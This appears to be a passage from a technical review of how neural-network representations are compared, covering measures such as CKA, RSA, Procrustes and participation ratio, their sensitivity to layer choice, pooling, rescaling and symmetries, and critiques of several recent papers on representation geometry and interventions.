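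The condition set also matters for images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compares 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Pairs of models with moderate similarity varied most from one dataset to another, and this held for both CKA and RSA. Similarity scores between self-supervised models, which learn without labels, carried over to new datasets better than scores between classifiers. The link between similarity and performance was strong on datasets from a single domain, such as one kind of object, and weak on specialised ones, such as medical images.

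### How far the measures agreed

Khaous and Wisniewski then held the vowels fixed and ranked the representations by RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes. The table shows the rank correlations between those rankings, first for all 27 representations and then without the untrained networks and the image model.

| Measures compared | All 27 | Remaining 16 | Remaining 16, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
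| RSA and Procrustes | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| CKA and Procrustes | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The eleven controls account for much of the agreement in the first column. If two measures both ranked those eleven last but their orderings were otherwise random, their rank correlation would still be 0.73. Few researchers need a measure to tell a trained speech model from an untrained one, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

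The three measures also gave similar gaps between trained models and spectral features, at 6.7% to 9.4% of the distance between each measure's own anchors. With fourteen English categories, moving from a subset at the 25th percentile of gap size to one at the 75th changed the gap by 0.053, or 10.7% of the distance between the anchors. This result is the main support for the claim in the paper's title.

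The evidence for the order of the models is more mixed. Among the sixteen representations in English, the rankings by RSA and by Procrustes had a rank correlation of 0.64. Rankings from two random sets of fourteen vowels had a correlation of 0.84, so changing the measure altered the order more than changing the vowels did. With sets of five vowels the correlation was 0.31, and changing the vowels had the larger effect. Khaous and Wisniewski trust rankings of models on inventories of typical size, but not rankings of languages by how well the models represent them, which changed substantially with the filter and the choice of distance.

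The comparison may also understate how much the choice of measure matters. RSA and linear CKA are closely related, and the reference has only two dimensions, so their results have less room to differ than they would in a comparison of two wide layers. Khaous and Wisniewski did not test CCA or neighbour overlap.

The paper is a preprint, and its magnitudes apply to the geometry of vowels. Its results on choosing and merging categories come from English alone. The narrow error bars for the choice of vowels come from repeated draws within English, whereas those for most other choices reflect variation between languages. These two kinds of uncertainty are not comparable, which weakens the paper's claim that the choice of vowels stands apart from every other choice.

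### The best layer

Researchers often report the score of a network's best layer. Spectral features have only one layer, so comparing them with that score means comparing a single attempt with the best of up to 25. The extra attempts raise the network's score by chance, as also happens when researchers take the highest similarity over many pairs of layers.

Khaous and Wisniewski estimated by simulation that layer selection inflates the trained models' lead by about 0.026, or 5.2% of the distance between the anchors. That is 46% of the median lead of 0.056. When they read every model at the same relative depth, the lead shrank by 0.024, or 4.9% of the anchor distance (interval 0.8% to 12%), so selection could account for anywhere from about a tenth of the lead to all of it. The paper is unclear about how the same-depth rule affects individual comparisons. Khaous and Wisniewski report in the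 main text that none of 32 survives the change, but write in an appendix that no baseline seriously challenges a speech model under either rule.

Comparing models at a fixed depth can also be unfair, since two models may store the same information at different depths. Choosing the layer on separate data avoids both problems. Khaous and Wisniewski tried a version of this, leave-one-out selection, on dSprites, a set of generated images whose shapes and positions are known exactly. ResNet-50, an image classifier, averaged 0.731 when they picked its best layer for each test, compared with 0.693 for raw pixels. With leave-one-out selection, it averaged 0.605, below raw pixels.

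Layer selection can also affect whether models appear to converge. Gröger and colleagues took the highest CKA over all pairs of layers and calibrated it against the highest score after shuffling. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the two maxima can come from different layers. Suppose two small models have a best score of 0.40, and every pair of their layers has a shuffled score of 0.10. Two large models have a best score of 0.50, from layers whose shuffled score is also 0.10, but another pair of their layers has a shuffled score of 0.40. The calibrated scores are (0.40 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.33 for the small models and (0.50 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.17 for the large ones. If the calibration used the shuffled score from the layers that produced the best score, the large models would score (0.50 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.44, higher than the small ones.

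Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers. Gröger and colleagues took the loss of the trend in CKA as evidence against global convergence, but the loss could therefore come partly from the protocol. Testing this would require calibrating each pair of layers separately on the same models.

### Averaging over tokens

A model produces one vector per token, but most comparisons need one vector per text. Researchers usually average the token vectors or keep the last one, a step called pooling. The average is itself a statistic that discards the order and spread of the token vectors and is more sensitive to outliers than a median.

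A median taken coordinate by coordinate has a different problem, because it depends on the choice of axes. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the median is (0, 0), but if we rotate the points by 45 degrees, take the median and rotate back, we get (0.5, 0.5). An analysis that uses median pooling therefore depends on the axes, even if the similarity measure applied afterwards is unaffected by rotation. In the vowel data the effect was small. Khaous and Wisniewski had used means for the representations and medians for the formants, and switching the representations to medians moved the gap by 0.8% of the distance between the anchors.

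Averaging also makes cosines depend on the length of the text. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model token vectors as a shared mean plus independent noise. The noise shrinks as more tokens enter the average, but the shared mean stays. If two single tokens have an average cosine of c, their formula implies that the averages of two texts with n tokens each have a cosine of about

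nc / (1 + (n − 1)c).

Averaging raises the cosine even when the vectors have nothing in common beyond the mean. For the earlier cloud with one coordinate fixed at 40, the cosine rises from 0.68 for single vectors to 0.96 for averages of ten. In the setting Mitra and Kumar simulated, with a weaker shared mean in 4,096 dimensions, it rises from 0.02 for single vectors to 0.71 for averages of a hundred.

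They tested the effect on a claim that language models trained on code represent other programming languages similarly to Python. Across 164 programming problems, the ratio of the programs' token counts explained 52–75% of the variation in similarity to Python. This is good evidence that length affects the score, but it doesn't support their explanation for Python's apparent central position. Python programs had the fewest tokens, and their formula gives shorter texts lower cosines, so length alone should make Python look less similar to the other languages.

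The choice of tokens can matter more than how researchers average them. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked the language model Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene in a caption and compared its vectors with those of DINOv2 for the matching image. With the same captions, images, models and measure, debiased CKA was 0.184 when they averaged over the tokens of the prompt and 0.410 when they averaged over the 128 tokens of the reply. The reply average scored higher than any single reply token, but the prompt average did not beat the best single prompt tokens, perhaps because early prompt tokens cannot draw on later ones. Wang and colleagues also warn that averaging can affect the alignment of unrelated representations, so a comparison of pooling methods needs shuffled pairs as a baseline.

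### Symmetries among the inputs

Some changes to a representation come from a symmetry in the inputs. In the earlier four-unit ring code, rotating all the preferred directions together changes the cosine between stimuli a quarter-turn apart but loses no information. The cosine between opposite stimuli is 0 at every rotation, so an analyst who tested only opposite pairs would miss the change. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that the choice of test stimuli can hide or exaggerate the effect.

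The effect is weaker with more units. If each unit still responds to half of the circle, the range of the cosine falls from 0.5 with four units to 0.10 with eight and 0.025 with sixteen. But the effect returns if each unit responds to a smaller part of the circle, and training can bring it back in a larger network. In one simulation, the fifteen units of a trained network gradually lined up along four directions, which then kept drifting.

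To see whether images produce the same effect, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reconstruct 180 rotated copies of a handwritten character. The networks differed in where their units' preferred angles lay on the circle. CKA between two networks fell as the offset between their preferred angles grew, with a correlation of −0.91, but the offset had no clear relation to reconstruction error. So a low CKA between two of these networks is not evidence that they do the task differently.

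The equivalence holds only for tasks that treat all rotations alike. A network that must distinguish a 6 from a 9, for example, has to depend on orientation. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that CKA depends on the starting angle in three standard image models, but they do not claim that those representations are functionally equivalent. Removing the effect would require a measure invariant to the symmetry, and designing one generally requires knowing the symmetry.

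### Different halves of the same layer

Analysts sometimes use only some of a layer's units, for example when they train a probe on selected units or remove others. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) measures how much the geometry depends on which units are used. It splits the units at random into two halves, uses each half to compute the cosine distance between every pair of inputs, and takes the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, averaged over 30 splits. A value near 1 means that the two halves give almost the same geometry.

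The statistic depends on the coordinates by design. Raju rotated one representation onto its principal components. Its stability fell from 0.90 to nearly 0, while its CKA with the original stayed at exactly 1. After the rotation, each large component lay along a single unit, so only one of the two halves of the units could contain it.

DINOv2 ranked in the bottom quarter of 170 vision models for stability on five of six image datasets, although its representations were among the best for classifying several of those datasets. On CIFAR-10, it had the lowest average stability of 36 model families (0.37) and the highest participation ratio (99).

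A high participation ratio lowers stability, but it does not fully explain this result. For a centred Gaussian cloud with participation ratio D, randomly oriented relative to its d units, the two halves should have a correlation of about (d − D)/(d + D). With 768 units and a participation ratio of 99, that is 0.77. DINOv2's much lower value suggests that its variance is spread unevenly across units, or that its cloud is far from Gaussian.

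An analysis of a subset of units can be reliable even when stability is low. Raju trained linear probes on 100 random halves of each model's units, and on CIFAR-10 DINOv2's probes varied less in accuracy than those of almost any other model family. Across models, how well a representation suited the classification task predicted this variation more consistently than stability did. With suitability held constant, more stable models had less variable probes on five of the six datasets. Raju did not test whether stability affects experiments that alter activations inside a network.

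## Testing a statistic against what the network does

Raju's stability score, like nearly every statistic discussed so far, depends only on the activations. In Cain's image classifiers, the final layer undid a change in geometry, so the predictions stayed the same. A much simpler change can affect predictions far more.

### A hundredfold rescaling

Suppose a linear layer has 100 uncorrelated units, each with variance 1, and the next layer takes weighted sums of them. We multiply the first unit's activation by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100. Every output stays exactly the same, but the participation ratio falls from 100 to

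(10,000 + 99)² / (10,000² + 99) ≈ 1.02.

Rescaling the layer lowers its effective rank from 100 to 1.11 and its 90% count from 90 to 1. Linear CKA between the original and rescaled layers is 0.10, and the normalised Procrustes similarity is 0.20. Only CCA gives a perfect score of 1, because it is invariant to every invertible linear map. Davari and colleagues had to shift points or retrain a network to lower CKA without changing accuracy, but two changes to the weights do the same here.

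Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every set of weights that gives a two-layer linear network its lowest possible error. Across these solutions, the hidden vectors can form almost any shape. In one example, they chose weights that arranged the items' hidden vectors in the outline of an elephant, while the outputs still gave each item's correct place in a hierarchy of categories.

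Additional constraints remove most of this freedom. The solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights all have the same matrix of inner products between inputs, which is determined by the training data alone. Braun and colleagues also found that robustness to noise in the weights forces a network into such a task-specific geometry, while robustness to noise in the inputs does not.

Rescaling the unit increases the hidden layer's total variance from 100 to 10,099. If we add independent noise of equal variance to every outgoing weight, the resulting output error is proportional to this total variance, so the rescaled network is about a hundred times as sensitive to such noise, even though it computes the same function. Rescaling also makes the unit less sensitive to noise in its incoming weights, but this reduces the total error from incoming-weight noise by only about 1%. Geometry can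 therefore be informative about robustness even where it reveals nothing about the outputs. The proofs cover linear networks, and simulations of nonlinear ones gave similar results.

### What a transformer rules out

In a transformer, whether the rescaling is possible depends on where the activations come from. It is not possible in the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm. Suppose 4,096 coordinates have variance 1 and we multiply one of them by 100. The root mean square stays near 1 for a token whose original value in that coordinate was 0, but it rises to about 3.3 for a token whose value was 2, and RMSNorm then shrinks all of that token's other coordinates by that factor. Because the shrinkage differs from token to token, no fixed change to the next weights can undo it.

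Rotations remain possible, but RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and a rotation would mix coordinates with different gains. In the single-author preprint *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) proves that if the gains stay in place and differ between coordinates, the only permissible rotations reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. With LayerNorm, only reorderings and one sign flip of the whole vector remain. In his tests on seven models, permissible changes moved the logits by at most 0.00013, whereas flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved them by about 106. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes how to restore the full set of rotations by multiplying the gains into the weight matrices that follow.

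LayerNorm also lets a statistic change when the outputs don't, because it subtracts each vector's average entry, a step that *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats as a separate matrix multiplication. If every part of the model reads the residual stream through LayerNorm, the component along (1, 1, …, 1) has no effect on the outputs. If the weights added enormous variance in that direction, the participation ratio would fall close to 1 but the outputs would stay the same. Subtracting each vector's average entry before computing a statistic prevents this.

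Attention and feed-forward blocks often allow rescaling that leaves the network's function exactly the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) lists the cases. In an attention head, one can multiply the value weights by a constant and divide the output weights by the same constant, or do the same with the query and key weights. In the SwiGLU feed-forward blocks of Llama-style models, each hidden unit is the product of a gate and a linear term, so scaling the linear term scales the unit, and the hundredfold example works. It also works for ReLU units, since ReLU(100x) = 100·ReLU(x), but not for GELU units, whose response curve changes shape when the input is rescaled.

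| Activations | Exact changes the outputs allow | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | rotation | fixed |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm | rotation that keeps (1, …, 1) in place, and any change along it | can fall close to 1 |
| Value vectors of all heads, side by side | one factor per head | can change |
| SwiGLU or ReLU hidden units | one positive factor per unit | can fall close to 1 |
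| GELU hidden units | reordering | fixed |

A participation ratio from the residual stream is thus better protected than one from a feed-forward layer, but only against changes of coordinates within one network. Sweeney notes that his theorem does not describe all transformers with the same outputs, and two separately trained models could still have different spectra.

### Equal accuracy, unequal variance

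Training also produces unequal scales without anyone rescaling a unit. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent yes-or-no features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new data. The last hidden layer had the same function for both features, which was to make the answer available to a linear output.

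The two features nevertheless differed greatly in variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in such a network the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the last hidden layer's variance and the hard one for around 5%. A plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one.

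When the easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one, its two answers lie about 3.2 times as far apart. The output layer can compensate with weights 3.2 times as large for the hard feature. Linear CKA, however, squares the variance, so an easy feature with 50% of the variance counts a hundred times as much as a hard one with 5%.

Comparisons between networks are therefore misleading. By RSA, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on the same set of hard features were less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy features from the same inputs.

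Lampinen and colleagues found two main causes of the gap in variance between easy and hard features. One is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned first keep more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which spread its variance over different intermediate patterns. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted variance from every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

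Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Part of this difference follows from how variance is calculated. A yes-or-no feature with frequency p explains variance equal to p(1 − p) times the squared distance between its two group averages. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one, so the rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance even if the network separated its two values just as widely.

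The bias towards easy features is not universal. In residual image networks, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although the networks learned colour faster. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, ended with a slight bias towards the hard feature.

An intervention confirmed that the network used both features. The researchers took the difference between a feature's average vectors for "yes" and "no" and added it to or subtracted it from the activations. This flipped the network's answers for that feature without affecting its other answers, except when the change was extremely large. A much smaller change was enough to flip the answers for the hard feature. That feature's low variance is therefore a misleading measure of its importance, but it shows how easily a disturbance could change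 the answer.

Giving every direction equal weight, regardless of its variance, would not solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the network has two outputs, so only two dimensions of its last hidden layer can affect its behaviour. An equally weighted statistic would mostly describe the other dimensions.

### Similarity as agreement between decoders

When choosing how a statistic weights directions, it helps to know what each weighting is good for. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that several similarity measures amount to comparing linear decoders. They choose a target, which is a list with one number per input, and train a decoder on each of two networks to predict it. The decoding similarity is the inner product of the two lists of predictions. Averaging it over many targets gives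 a score for the two representations.

With M inputs and centred activations X, the decoder's weights w maximise

(1/M) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw,

where the matrix G sets the penalty for large weights or large predictions. The solution is w = G⁻¹Xᵀz/M.

All of the measures correspond to the same distribution of tasks, but they differ in the penalty. In this distribution, the target values for different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, as they would be if each were set by an independent coin flip.

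| Measure | What the decoder pays for | Strength of its response to a direction of variance v |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | large weights | proportional to v |
| CCA | large predictions | the same for every v |
| GULP | both | v/(v + λ) |

Boix-Adsera and colleagues introduced the GULP distance in 2022. Its parameter λ sets how heavily it penalises the weights. With λ = 1, the response is 0.91 for a direction of variance 10 and 0.5 for a direction of variance 1. The ratio of these responses is about 1.8, which lies between the ratios for CKA and CCA. Computing the CKA and CCA scores also requires dividing the average decoding similarity by its value for each network compared with itself.

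The four-point example shows that the average can hide a task only one network can do. Its centred points vary along (1, 1) with variance 4.5 and along (1, −1) with variance 0.5. A second network that keeps only the first direction can still separate A and C from B and D, but it can't separate A and D from B and C as the first network can, because that distinction lies entirely along (1, −1). Linear CKA between the two networks is still 0.99. The decoder's response to each direction is proportional to its variance, so the missing task makes up only 0.25 of the 20.5 in the first network's average squared prediction.

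Coin-flip targets are also unlike most real tasks, which usually give similar inputs similar labels. With coin-flip targets, two photographs of the same cat get unrelated labels. Harvey and colleagues provide a general formula that accepts correlated targets or a single target, and suggest it could suit comparisons with a specific hypothesis. For the two-feature networks, a researcher could measure directly how well the decoders for the hard feature agree.

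Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations guarantees a small average difference between decoders. A small average difference between decoders also limits the Procrustes distance, but this limit loosens as the representations differ in more directions. For example, suppose the average squared difference between decoders is 0.01. If the difference between the two matrices of inner products has a participation ratio of 2, the squared Procrustes distance is at most 0.14. If that ratio is 100, the bound rises to 1, half the maximum possible value of 2. Procrustes distance can therefore reflect many small differences that barely affect an average decoder.

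Similarity can also be defined without geometry. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), two representations are similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input. By this definition, a layer and an invertibly scrambled copy of it are equivalent, even if no linear decoder could use the copy. A linear decoder is a more realistic stand-in for the next layer, but it measures only the information that can be extracted, which the network may not use.

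### Measuring distance by the effect on outputs

The network's own later layers can replace the hypothetical decoders. Let J be the Jacobian from a hidden layer to the outputs, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each unit. A small displacement δ in the hidden layer changes the outputs by about Jδ, so we can define its length as the norm of Jδ. In the rescaled layer, a displacement along the first unit is 100 times as large and the matching entries of J are one hundredth as large, so its length stays the same. The length also stays the same under any other invertible change of coordinates that the later layers undo. Mathematicians call this measure of length a pullback metric because it carries the distance between outputs back to an earlier space.

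The natural way to compare a language model's outputs is by a distance between probability distributions. The Fisher metric provides one for small changes. In the last layer, the squared Fisher length of a displacement is the variance of the logit changes it causes, with each token weighted by the probability the model gives it. Half of this variance approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much a distribution has changed.

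The causal inner product, which Park and colleagues implement by whitening the unembedding vectors, is closely related to the Fisher metric. When one transforms the text vectors to match, the squared length of a displacement is again the variance of the logit changes, but every token in the vocabulary has equal weight. For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, and in some context "cat" and "dog" each have a probability of nearly 50% and "xylem" has 0.01%. Under the causal inner product, a displacement that raises only the logit of "cat" by 1 has a squared length of 0.22, and so does one that raises only the logit of "xylem" by 1. Under the Fisher metric, the squared lengths are 0.25 for "cat" and 0.0001 for "xylem".

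| Metric | What it costs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal inner product | one covariance matrix for the whole model | last layer only; all tokens matter equally |
| Fisher metric | a new matrix for every text, plus derivatives through the later layers if used on a hidden layer | small displacements |
| Pullback from other outputs | derivatives through the later layers for every input | small displacements; a meaningful distance between outputs |

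A metric based on outputs describes only what a layer contributes to the answer and discards everything else the layer contains. This is a drawback in a network with few outputs. In the two-feature network, all but two directions of the last hidden layer would have length zero.

Metric similarity analysis (MSA), from *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds*, also uses pullback metrics but usually looks in the other direction. It assumes that the inputs lie on a smooth surface and measures how far a small step along that surface moves the hidden activations. If J is now the Jacobian from the surface to the hidden layer, each network has a matrix G = JᵀJ at every point. MSA finds the directions in which the two networks' squared stretching differs by the largest and smallest factors, λ₁ and λₘ, and computes

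1 − √(λₘ/λ₁).

It then averages this distance over the surface. If one network stretches both directions of a sheet equally and the other stretches one direction twice as much, the distance is 0.5. If the second network stretches both directions twice as much, the distance is 0.

In the paper's main test, networks with one hidden layer classified points in a square. Those with small initial weights learned new features, while those with large ones stayed close to their random starting state. The two kinds were almost identical under Procrustes, but under MSA they were less similar to each other than networks of the same kind trained from different seeds. Similarity under MSA also decreased as networks differed in more training choices.

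These results concern the geometry of the hidden layer, which MSA does not weight by its effect on the outputs. If each unit in the 100-unit example copies one input, MSA gives a distance of 0.99 between the original and rescaled layers, nearly the maximum, although the outputs are identical. The paper calls the relation between this geometry and the outputs an open question. MSA also needs the network's function, not just its activations, and a well-described input surface of few dimensions. This usually means studying a small slice of the possible inputs when they are images, and first fitting a model to densely sampled data when working with brain recordings. For generative models, the paper replaces the hidden-layer metric with the Fisher metric of the distribution of generated images, and applies this to Stable Diffusion XL on a two-dimensional sheet of text prompts.

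### Effective dimension and accuracy

Most claims that geometry matters for performance rest on correlations across models. In the preprint *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) measured the participation ratio of the final representation in 52 image classifiers from 13 architecture families, all trained on ImageNet. The participation ratio's correlation with accuracy, controlling for the number of parameters, was 0.75 for activations from CIFAR-10 images and 0.67 for activations from ImageNet images. Models from the same family resemble one another, so these 52 models provide weaker evidence than 52 independent ones would.

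The sign reverses for text, with a correlation of −0.96 among eight language encoders fine-tuned to classify sentences as positive or negative. The most accurate model had a participation ratio of 1.27 and the least accurate 4.43. The preprint attributes a different reversal, between encoders that compress and text generators that expand, to their training objectives. That explanation does not account for the reversal between images and text, since both kinds of classifier sort inputs into classes.

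The number of classes may be a better explanation. If a classifier gathers each of K equally common classes at one point and spaces the points evenly, the participation ratio is K − 1. That is 1 for classifying sentences as positive or negative, and 999 for ImageNet. As models become more accurate, their ratio might fall toward K − 1 when there are few classes and rise toward it when there are many. The other results mostly fit. In a three-class language task, where K − 1 is 2, the best of four models had a ratio of 1.89 and the others had 3.4 to 5.2. In eleven networks trained on CIFAR-10, where K − 1 is 9, the ratio rose from 1.9 in the least accurate to 4.2 in the most accurate. If this explanation is right, the participation ratio reflects how far a model has separated its classes, and a high or low value has no general meaning.

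Yadav also reports a correlation of 0.69 across 15 text generators, but this is between the final layer's participation ratio and the logarithm of that same ratio divided by the first layer's. The two would tend to correlate anyway, and the test did not measure accuracy.

The preprint claims that interventions on three CIFAR-10 classifiers establish causation in both directions. Adding noise to the last hidden layer of ResNet-18 raised its participation ratio from 9.8 to 229 and lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. In DenseNet-121, the ratio rose by 666 and accuracy fell by 76 points. But noise both raises a layer's dimension and damages its information, so the experiment cannot show which caused the drop in accuracy. The relationship is also the reverse of the one across the 52 ImageNet models, where higher dimension went with higher accuracy.

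The second intervention kept only the leading principal components of ResNet-18's activations. With 16 components, the participation ratio fell by 1.0 and accuracy by 0.02 points. This is evidence that the network didn't need the discarded directions, but not that a lower ratio helps. Accuracy was intact with nine components but fell by 3 points with eight. Spacing ten classes evenly takes nine directions, so accuracy probably depended on whether the necessary directions were kept.

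An intervention supports a causal claim about a statistic only if other ways of changing the same statistic have the same effect. The participation ratio fails this test because adding noise, removing components and rescaling all change it, but their effects on accuracy range from none to a collapse.

### Steering along a curve

Interventions can be more informative when they test a specific arrangement of activations instead of a single number. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a research post from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a model trained to predict the next image of a simulated car in a valley, given the current state and a push to the left or right. The model's vectors for images of the car at different positions form a curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other. Such a plot is weak evidence on its own, because smooth data tend to produce curves.

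The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to the vectors and moved an activation along it. The car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved the activation along a straight line between two positions, the image became garbled partway. Some lines passed through another part of the curve, and at that point the car jumped to the corresponding position.

If a model's activations lie on a unit circle, the straight line between two points a third of the way round from each other passes within 0.5 of the centre, through a region where the model has never had an activation. The path along the circle stays at a distance of 1 from the centre. Steering along a straight line works in Lampinen and colleagues' networks because a yes-or-no feature has no intermediate values to pass through.

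Some of the success on the curve is unsurprising, because replacing a model's vector for one image with its vector for another should make it predict what follows the second image. It is more informative that points between the observed vectors also gave sensible pictures. Straight lines may have failed because the model depends on the shape of the curve, or because it handles any unfamiliar activations badly, as GPT-2 does in the plateau experiments. Moving equally far off the curve in other directions would help to separate these explanations. In either case, the curve is the better guide for steering, at least in this small model. The character-counting experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku provide stronger evidence about a language model, because they changed one subspace and traced which attention heads used it.

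Interventions can also give misleading results, as Lampinen and colleagues describe. Researchers usually use principal components, regression or clustering to choose which features to change, and these methods favour features with high variance. An experiment can confirm that such a feature affects behaviour and still miss others that matter as much. A large change to one feature can also override the contributions of the others and make that feature look like the only cause.

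Their extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which allows a program to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result is correct once decrypted, but its encrypted form is designed to reveal nothing without the key. Any search that began with geometry would fail on a network that worked this way. Such computation is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason trained networks use simpler formats.

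Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a full account of the system's behaviour. In the two-feature network, a researcher who lists both outputs will notice that changing the easy feature never alters the hard answer, and will know there is a second representation to find. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's behaviours to check against.
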